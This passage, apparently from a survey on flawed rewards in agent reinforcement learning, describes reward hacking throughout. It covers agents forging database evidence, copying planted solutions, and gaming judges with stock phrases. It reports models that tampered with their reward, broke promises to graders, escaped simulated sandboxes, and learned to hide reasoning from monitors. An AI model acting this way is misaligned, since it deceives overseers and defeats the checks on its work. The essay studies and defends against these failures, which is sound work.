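How much reward error stops learning also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.85% on a mathematics benchmark with correct rewards and 72.02% when the program reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. It learned nothing when half were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where D was still 0.4. Cai and colleagues found that another Llama model lost general ability when they trained it on noisy rewards for mathematics. Its score on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Training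 can therefore fail, rather than just slow down, even when D is positive.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the relevance of such experiments. Real rule-based checkers are usually deterministic, so a rule that rejects "1,200" will do so every time. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They drew new errors each time a problem came up, so their results don't cover a checker that always makes the same mistake.

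### Errors that the agent learns to cause

An agent can learn to produce systematic false passes but not random ones. Suppose a judge passes every successful run and any failed run whose closing message contains the sentence "All changes have been verified." Before training, the airline agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, and 10% of its failed runs contain the sentence. That makes e− 0.10, e+ 0 and D 0.90, so the judge looks excellent.

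GRPO reinforces the sentence each time it earns a reward. If the sentence spreads to 90% of failed runs while the success rate stays at 10%, the judge passes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 91% of all runs. Correcting for the original error rates would then give an estimated success rate of (0.91 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 90%. Those error rates were accurate when the developer measured them, but training has since made the sentence more common in failed runs.

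Cai and colleagues show what their forward method leaves uncorrected in such cases:

remaining bias = Cov(w, G | R*)

Here w is the run's weight in the update, G is the change to the model that would make the run more likely, and R* is the true reward. The covariance is zero if errors don't depend on how the agent behaved, apart from whether it succeeded. If some behaviour makes a false pass more likely, the covariance is not zero and the update pushes the model towards that behaviour.

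The harm a faulty checker does in training depends on the fault. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with checkers deliberately made to pass wrong answers containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it gave too little advantage over answering correctly. The damage also depended on how often the model used the trigger before training, since a model can't be rewarded for something it never does.

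Models also find faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that could be fooled by typical reasoning openers, 94.26% of the model's answers became just "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

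Not every systematic error has such consequences. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the survey also covers, weak unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. Systematic false fails usually slow learning or lower the final result, but they can also steer the agent, for instance away from a correct method that the checker always rejects.

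Error rates can also change without the agent exploiting the reward, because better agents make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They note that researchers have rarely measured such changes during reinforcement learning. It is safest to keep labelling new samples of runs throughout training.

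### When the judge's scores rise and quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this kind of divergence over a whole training run. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate questions and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

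On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A developer who watched only the training judge's score would have seen steady progress.

Almost all of the training judge's mistakes were false passes. The opposite error, rejecting a criterion that the stronger judge accepted, never affected more than 3.1% of criteria. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content. By then, every answer to a science question ran to the length limit.

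The stronger judge can be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. Its errors could have changed as the answers changed, but Yang and colleagues consider this less likely because the answers visibly turned into templates and the scores fell most on criteria that required real content.

One remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

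This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. The peak scores were similar with and without the change, and on the medical questions the ordinary model did better at its peak than the modified one did late in training. Checking progress with an independent judge and stopping near the peak would therefore have worked about as well. The two methods can be combined, and both cost much less than using the stronger judge throughout.

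These experiments used written answers, not agents that act through tools. But an agent's final message is also text, and a judge that scores tidy summaries too highly could reward it in the same way.

### Checks at intermediate steps

A reward for the final result gives GRPO no information about which step went wrong. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead reward each action, in games where a program can calculate good moves. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a search program finds the shortest solutions from the current position. A move that starts one of these solutions gets +1, any other legal move gets 0, and an illegal or unreadable move gets −1.

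At each position, the model proposes four moves, and training compares their rewards. The program then plays one of the highest-scoring moves and repeats the process. This provides a training signal even in games the model loses. It also makes the comparison fairer, because all four moves start from the same position.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rates were:

| Game | Before training | Reward for the result | Reward for each move |
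|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The two methods used different total amounts of computation, which may explain part of the difference. The benefit also depended heavily on correct rewards. When Yuan and colleagues randomly swapped the rewards of 20% of legal moves in Sokoban, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%, which is not meaningfully different given the variation between tests. In both cases, most of the advantage over a reward for the result disappeared.

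More checks create more chances for error. If each move in a 20-move game is scored with a 20% error rate, the game produces four wrong rewards on average. The scores also determine which move the program plays, so a wrong reward can leave it in a worse position for the rest of the game.

For most agent tasks, no program can calculate the best next action. A trained model can score the steps instead, but the agent may exploit that model's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so much of the apparent improvement was in wording.

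Yuan and colleagues had a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggest what the agent should do at each step of customer service tasks from *τ²-bench*. Tool calls earned a reward if they matched the suggestion, and a separate matcher compared the meaning of the agent's messages to the customer with that of the suggested ones. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded in 46.4% of attempts at airline tasks held out from training, compared with 34.8% after training on results alone and 26.1% before training. On held-out retail tasks, the figures were 55.3%, 43.4% and 41.5%.

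These gains show that step rewards can be useful even when the checker is imperfect. But the airline test had only 23 tasks, and the agent improved only slightly on telecom tasks, which it was not trained on. The method also passes on the expert's arbitrary choices and mistakes. If the expert would look up the fare rules before opening the booking, the agent may lose the reward for doing the reverse, although either order is fine. And if the expert forgets to ask for the customer's consent, the agent will learn to skip that step too.

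## When the agent can alter or read what the check relies on

A state check relies on stored facts instead of anyone's claims, but the agent works in the same environment that stores those facts. An agent with a terminal may be able to open, edit or delete the files that the check will read. The check can then report the state correctly and still reward a run that didn't do the task. This can happen in four ways:

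| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the evidence | An airline agent writes a refund into the table without paying one |
| The agent finds the expected answer | A coding agent comes across the reference solution and copies it |
| The agent meets the check by a route the task did not intend | An agent asked to speed up a program stores the results for the inputs that the check uses |
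| The task is impossible, so only a shortcut scores | A test contradicts the instructions, and the agent writes code that treats the test as a special case |

Checking the state more carefully won't expose the invented refund, because the row is in the table. An agent can even alter its reward. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model changed its own reward so that it was always a perfect 100, and did not tell the user.

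If an agent copies the reference solution, its result is correct, and only the record of its actions shows where the result came from. Training then reinforces searching for answers, which is useless when there are none to find. Agents also often earn reward in unintended ways by exploiting checks that are merely incomplete, like the weak tests described earlier, except that the agent now looks for the gap.

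Impossible tasks can teach an agent to cheat under GRPO. The agent learns nothing from a group in which every run fails, but if one run passes by cheating, training strongly reinforces it, and no honest run can ever earn the same reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a benchmark's scorer worked. The report traces the attack to attempts to cheat on tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

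*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited the checks for 1,860 tasks given to agents that use a terminal. The researchers told three models to pass each check without doing the task, but the models could not see the checking code. A model judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as cheating, and these runs came from 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. The researchers examined the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found none wrongly classed as cheating. The 22% measures how many of the checks these models could cheat, not how often models cheat without being told to, and better attackers would probably find more.

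### Planting shortcuts to see who uses them

To measure how often agents cheat without being told to, researchers must be able to detect cheating. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) made this easier in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting the shortcuts themselves, an idea they took from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which had applied it to text-based games.

A program copied the reference solution and tests for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into a folder called `admin` in the agent's environment. Monitoring software logged every read or write of these files. After the run, the checking program read the log, which recorded any use of this shortcut as part of the world state, so no judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour.

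Roth and colleagues tested five models with five versions of the instructions, once per task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed at least one planted file:

| Model | No instruction | Warned of a possible vulnerability | Warned of an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
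| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's README as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. An agent without further instructions could reasonably think it was allowed to look. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. Such openness is much better than concealed cheating, but a reward based on the tests would reinforce both equally.

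The second column is more relevant because those agents were warned to avoid unintended solutions but not told where the shortcut was. A developer usually can't tell them, since nobody knows about the vulnerability yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the warning, but the difference was only 11 runs and could be due to chance.

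More specific instructions worked better, but some agents found ways around the wording. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could still run the scripts inside. When warned of a leak, Claude Opus 5 looked at the reference solution for its method and treated this as different from taking the answer.

Agents used the shortcuts more often on harder tasks. This is bad for training because honest passes are rare on those tasks, so a dishonest pass gets a larger advantage.

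Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the log covers only the planted files. But the log doesn't record why an agent opened a file, so the rates could include agents that opened a planted file by accident while searching every file for a keyword. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described its reading of a test as accidental, though it then used what it found.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran all the models except Gemini on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other shortcuts.

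The AI security company Gray Swan runs a public tracker of 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Some newer models do well on that benchmark. Gray Swan (2026) reports rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the models that cheated least, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither source explains how the tracker detects cheating, so these rates aren't comparable with those for the planted files.

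### What agents learn from checks they can cheat

Cheating in training may affect how an agent behaves on other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own faulty environments, including some where a model had already cheated during a real training run and others where reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

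Anthropic then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents. Another language model produced all the tool results, so nothing the agent did affected real systems. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change.

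The change was mostly limited to graded tasks. Qi and colleagues, who ran the experiment at Anthropic, found the model no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But it could be made to comply with such requests if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The damage could still extend to an agent's ordinary work, which often includes tests and automatic checks that the agent may mistake for a grader.

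Anthropic's summary doesn't report how often any of this happened. The company also chose all 80 environments because they were faulty, whereas it flagged just over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems of any kind. The experiment therefore shows what concentrated exposure to bad checks can do, but it doesn't measure how much damage a few of them cause.

The effects spread further in an earlier experiment, a 2025 Anthropic study discussed in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. A model received hints about how to cheat and then trained on real coding environments. When it learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Presenting cheating as acceptable during training prevented these other behaviors, though the model still learned to cheat.

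The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, these models reliably learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour was less consistent. How far the effects spread therefore seems to depend on the model and the training. Whether learning one kind of cheating leads to another also varies by model. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models then cheated more on the new exploits whether or not the prompt asked for it, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

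### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking, an agent's tendency to follow its beliefs about the grader, is hard to detect because a reward-seeking agent may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by changing what models believed.

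They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour, f, and a user or developer who wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f) − (rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite)

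The gap is zero if a model ignores both sides, positive if it tends to side with the grader, and negative if it tends to side with the other party. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a training run that aimed only at capabilities:

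| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little during training. The later versions had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just to the documents' claims in general.

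These results don't show that faulty checks caused the change, because the versions also differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received overall. The results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Some models recognized the tests and chose the user's preference because they expected a grader to reward that, which would make them look less reward-seeking than they were.

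A comparison with models trained to cheat is more direct. The average gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the gap rose far less in Kimi K2.5 after similar training. Redwood had already judged that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

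### Protecting the evidence

The most direct protection is to run the check from outside, on a clean copy. Coding tasks usually work this way already, as described earlier. The training program should also discard any changes the agent made to the tests and run the original tests in a container that the agent never entered. This requires a second container for every run, and it works only if the program can move the result there. If the task is to configure a server, the result is the server itself, so the program has to inspect it as the agent left it. The program should at least use its own tools, since the agent may have changed those on the server.

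Another option is to deny the agent write access to the evidence, as *τ-bench* does by allowing changes only through the airline's tools. This works well for customer service but less well for an agent learning to administer computers, which needs broad permissions to practise. Logs of the agent's actions should also be stored outside its reach. The monitoring software in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench is installed in the agent's environment, so an agent with enough permissions might be able to interfere with it.

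Withholding the tests is also standard for coding tasks. It leads to false fails like those in OpenAI's audits when the tests require something that the task description leaves out. More precise descriptions help, but they take work to write.

Developers also have to remove answers from the environment, including copies in a repository's saved history or in a store of downloaded packages. Cutting off internet access removes another source of answers but rules out tasks that need the internet. Neither step removes what the model has memorized. GPT-5.2, for example, reproduced from memory a Django parameter that the task had not clearly specified.

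Developers can easily filter out impossible tasks when a reference solution exists, by confirming that the solution passes the check. Otherwise, they may have to run trial attempts and discard every task that no model solves. Some of those tasks will be difficult but possible, and a stronger agent might have learned the most from them. Anthropic asks organizations that test its models on cybersecurity to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to complete an impossible one. Impossible tasks are still useful for testing a finished model, and Anthropic has added one to its pre-release tests.

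These precautions take considerable time at scale. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Even then, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

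Training a model to have good values first doesn't remove the need for these precautions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), versions of gpt-oss-20b that had received character training still cheated when they later practised on coding tasks with faulty checks. However, Anthropic found that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating, so the result may depend on the method.

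### A judge that looks only for cheating

A developer can also have a model judge read the record for signs of cheating, while the state check decides whether the task was done:

R = S × (1 − C)

S is again 1 if the state check passes and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the judge finds cheating and 0 otherwise. As with the gate described earlier, the judge can't turn a failed state check into a pass.

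Suppose 130 of 1,000 runs pass the state check, 100 honestly and 30 by cheating. If the judge flags 80% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones, 95 honest runs and 6 cheating runs keep their reward. The share of rewards that go to cheating falls from 23% to 6%, but five honest runs lose their reward and every run that passes the state check requires a model call.

However, the reward then depends again on a model's judgment, which has the systematic errors described in the previous section, so the 80% detection rate may not last. The agent may also learn to hide what it does. When Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments to detect attempts to probe or escape them, it modified the design to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the classifier. The company also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to conceal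 its actual reasoning.

Developers can detect some cheating without a judge by planting files and logging whether the agent opens them. But this catches only the shortcuts that the developers thought to plant, and an agent penalized for opening the files might just learn to recognize which ones are planted.

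## Tasks whose success no stored state records

The airline agent's work leaves a record in a database that a program can read. Much of the other work people want agents to do leaves no such record, or leaves it where the trainer can't use it.

### Why the check is missing

| Why there is no check | Example | What the training environment holds after the run |
|---|---|---|
| The product is text, and its quality is the aim | A research report | The report |
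| The result comes later or elsewhere | A sales plan, a protocol for a laboratory experiment | The plan or protocol |
| The result is in someone's mind | An explanation that a patient should understand | The explanation |
| Success means that something did not happen | Protecting a company's network from a break-in | A network with no break-in |
| The trainer can't read the record | A refund paid by an outside card processor | The airline's note of the request |

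When an agent writes a research report, the environment stores the text, but no stored value records the report's quality, and careful readers may disagree about it. Comparing the text with a reference report helps little, because two good reports on the same question may share few sentences.

A sales plan has an objective result, but it arrives months later and depends on much besides the plan. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Waiting for the result doesn't fully solve the problem, because GRPO compares several runs at the same task, and a company that carries out one of eight sales plans can't return the market to its starting point to try the next. A laboratory could test eight protocols side by side,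 but it would have to pay for materials and staff time for each one.

When success depends on what a person feels or understands, the trainer can ask that person. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests rewards based on whether a user found a cake tasty or how much a headache hurts. People are good judges of their own headaches, but a patient can misunderstand an explanation and sincerely believe she understood it. Asking her when she should take each tablet is a better test, though it covers only part of what she needs to know. Training also needs many thousands of such conversations, so a developer would probably use simulated patients, and the result would be text written by another model.

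Checking that something didn't happen is easy, but the result is weak evidence about the agent's work. Suppose attackers break into 1% of unprotected networks in a month, and good work by the agent halves that risk. An agent that does nothing will pass 99% of the time. A trainer would need about 2,400 runs with good work and 2,400 with none before the expected difference in break-ins was twice its standard error. Staging an attack on a copy of the network gives a much clearer signal, but it rewards protection only against the attacks the trainer thought to stage.

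The card processor's ledger records the outcome, but the trainer lacks access to it. The processor could run the check itself and return only a pass or a fail, which would keep the customers' data private. Otherwise, the trainer has to infer the outcome from messages, as with the proxy state described earlier.

### A research report with citations

Suppose a city council asks an agent whether a four-day week would make its staff more productive. The agent searches the web and writes a report with 20 cited claims. Code can check whether each linked page exists, whether each quotation appears on it, and whether the figures in the report match those in the source.

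The report could pass all of these checks and still mislead the council. Every study it cites might come from companies that volunteered for a trial because they expected it to go well. The agent might have left out studies that found no effect, which code can't detect by checking what the report contains. Even if the agent selected the studies fairly, its conclusion might not follow from them, for instance if it applied results from software companies to a city's bus drivers.

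A reward based only on the checkable part can favour the worse report. In two of four hypothetical runs at this task, the agent compares conflicting studies and converts their results to a common measure. The code can't find two of each report's 20 converted figures in the sources, so these reports score 0.9. In the other two runs, the agent copies 20 sentences from favourable press releases and scores 1.0. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so under GRPO the copied reports have an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. The advantages would be the same if the careful reports had scored 0.

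Training would therefore move the agent's effort towards claims that are easy to match. An agent limited to ten searches gains nothing by using three of them to look for contrary evidence, and each difficult comparison could lower its reward. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write research reports. Their example of reward hacking in this setting is copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

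Adding a judge's score for selection and reasoning can reverse the result. If the judge gives the careful reports 0.8 and the copied ones 0.3, and the reward is the average of both scores, the careful reports get 0.85 and the copied ones 0.65. The careful reports then get the advantage of +1. This works only if the judge notices what is missing, which may require knowing the literature better than the agent does.

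More elaborate checks of the citations don't remove this difficulty. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a reward based on how much an agent's assessment changes when the evidence it cites is altered. This can expose a citation that had no effect on the assessment, but an agent that does rely on one-sided evidence would pass. An agent can also support its claims well and still leave out facts that belong in the answer. On 47 expert questions about disease-causing gene variants, an agent built by Shao and colleagues was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini in how well its sources supported its claims, but those systems included more of the facts that the experts expected.

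### Scoring against a rubric

The most common substitute for a check is a rubric written for the particular task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and listed the criteria a good answer should meet, 7.5 on average. In one version, a judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of the available points the answer earns, like the Universal Verifier's process score. In the other, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Models trained with the single rating did better overall, although that rating is harder to audit.

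One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose should be smaller, and up to 8 for other details. An answer that applied the formula correctly to the patient's data but recommended the full 780 could still earn 8 of the 22 points, minus a one-point penalty for ignoring the danger of overcorrection. As with office documents, a gate on the essential fact would prevent this.

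In the most informative experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that doctors' rubrics score, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
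| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and giving it both helped most. So part of the benefit comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, whatever form the judge receives it in. The paper's headline gain of up to 31% is a relative improvement from another experiment, which also compared a judge given rubrics with one given neither rubrics nor a reference answer.

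GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and the paper's main evaluation, so some of the gain could reflect that judge's scoring biases. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the training judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to fall. However, Gunjal and colleagues also found a relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where scores depend much less on the judge. Their models answered questions without using tools, so the results don't show how well the method works for agents.

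Shao and colleagues applied rubrics to an agent that searches the web and reads papers. Before training, a program searches for each question, and a model writes an initial rubric from what the search finds. The rubric then changes as training proceeds:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the question.
2. A model reads all the attempts, with the material that each one found, and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that the current rubric misses, and others penalize faults such as copying.
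3. A judge scores every attempt on every criterion.
4. The program drops criteria on which all attempts score the same, because they can't affect the advantages, and keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

The model that writes the rubrics sees search results from several attempts, so it can have more information than the agent had in any single attempt, even if it is no more capable than the agent. When the agent's 8-billion-parameter starting model also wrote the rubrics and judged the reports, 1,000 training steps raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.4 points. When stronger GPT models did both, the gain was 5.7 points.

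The full training run took the agent much further:

| | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model with search tools | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5's runs | 53.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with changing rubrics | 65.6 |

Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, but reinforcement learning raised the score on all four benchmarks, by 6.4 to 16.0 points. Allowing the rubrics to change, rather than using only the initial ones, raised the agent's average by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

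A shorter experiment with fixed rubrics shows a pattern like the one in the four-day-week example. After 500 steps, the score on a benchmark that weights citation quality heavily had risen from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on the other three benchmarks had changed by less than 2 points, and two of them had fallen. The agent may have learned to cite before it learned to analyse, but the topic could explain the pattern instead, because the experiment used only scientific questions and the benchmark that improved also covers science. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always mean better benchmark scores.

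### Judges that look things up

A judge without outside information may prefer a plausible but wrong report to a correct one. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that can search for evidence before it decides which of two long answers is better.

To create the training examples, a model wrote a question about a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document was labelled as the better one, which produced more than 27,000 pairs without any human labels. The judge earned a reward for choosing the better answer. If it chose correctly, it also earned an additional reward for using suitable tools.

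On 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, guessing would be right half the time:

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

Tools helped the untrained judges only a little, much as access to the live environment did little for untrained judges of computer tasks. Although the last row compares two different judges, it suggests that training on the pairs explains only part of the result and that the judge also needs to be able to look things up.

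The labels assume that an answer written with the document is better. On the medical pairs, three of the four untrained commercial or general-purpose models did worse than chance without tools, and DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the labelled answer 33% of the time. Either the models wrongly preferred fluent answers written from memory, or some of those answers were better than answers tied to a single document. If some labels are wrong, the trained judge's 91.3% partly measures how well it detects which answer had the document. On two outside benchmarks, the judge averaged 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a trained judge that didn't use tools. One of those benchmarks has short answers, which leave less to look up.

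Hu and colleagues also used the judge to select runs for other models to imitate. They report that those models improved more than they did by imitating runs that existing judges selected. For the council's report, such a judge could search for studies that the agent left out, but it would still have to decide whether the omission was unfair, which it could not look up in any source.

### Learning from human examples alongside a check

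A developer who can't define good work may still have many examples of it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a check with a second model, called a discriminator, that learns to tell human work from the trained model's work. The reward is

R = S × D

where S is again the result of the check, 1 or 0, and D is the probability, according to the discriminator, that a person produced it. If two bug fixes pass the tests and the discriminator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the more human-looking fix gets three times the reward.

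The discriminator continues to learn during training. If the model starts to overuse a phrase or structure that initially passed as human, the discriminator can learn to associate that overuse with machine-written text. A fixed trick therefore brings less reward than it would with an unchanging judge.

Damani and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the model kept its changes about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone reached a similar accuracy, but that model often rewrote whole programs.
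- In story writing, the share of stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone also improved the win rate, but the stories became less varied.
- In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Training on the checker alone led the model to exploit the fault.

The stories had no objective check, so another language model compared each story with a human-written one, and its verdict replaced S. A different, stronger model judged the final results, which reduces the risk that they reflect only the training judge's preferences.

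The method can teach only what a comparison with human work reveals. When Damani and colleagues left out the tests in bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate. A discriminator might likewise teach the research agent to write like an experienced analyst without teaching it to reach sound conclusions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also proposes to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing, because models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

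### Tasks built backwards from a known answer

Another approach is to start with the answer and construct a task that leads to it. Jason Wei calls this kind of preparation front-loading, because establishing the answer before training makes each attempt easy to check. His examples include an answer key for a mathematics competition and tests for a programming problem.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) does this for one part of writing a research report. A 4-billion-parameter agent receives a passage from a published paper and has to find the paper that the author cited there. It can take up to five actions, such as searching or reading a result, and earns a reward only if its final choice matches the author's. The published citation supplies the answer, so nobody has to judge the choice. *ATTRICITE* calls this a proxy for identifying sources faithfully. Another paper might support the passage just as well,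 and rejecting it would then be a false fail.

The same idea can cover whole fields of knowledge. General-Reasoner, a 2025 project, turned material from many subjects into 230,000 questions with known answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the project's 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 77.0% on a mathematics benchmark and 50.0% on difficult science questions, while the untrained model scored 71.6% and 43.4%.

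The conversion also changes the task. An agent that practises on questions with known answers, such as "Which of these trials found no effect on output?", may become better at finding trials. But these questions specify what to look for, so the agent doesn't have to decide which evidence matters, as it would with the council's question.

### Waiting for the real result

If the result comes later, a training program can store the run and add the reward once it is known. Forecasting is the best-studied case, because thousands of public events have clear outcomes every week.

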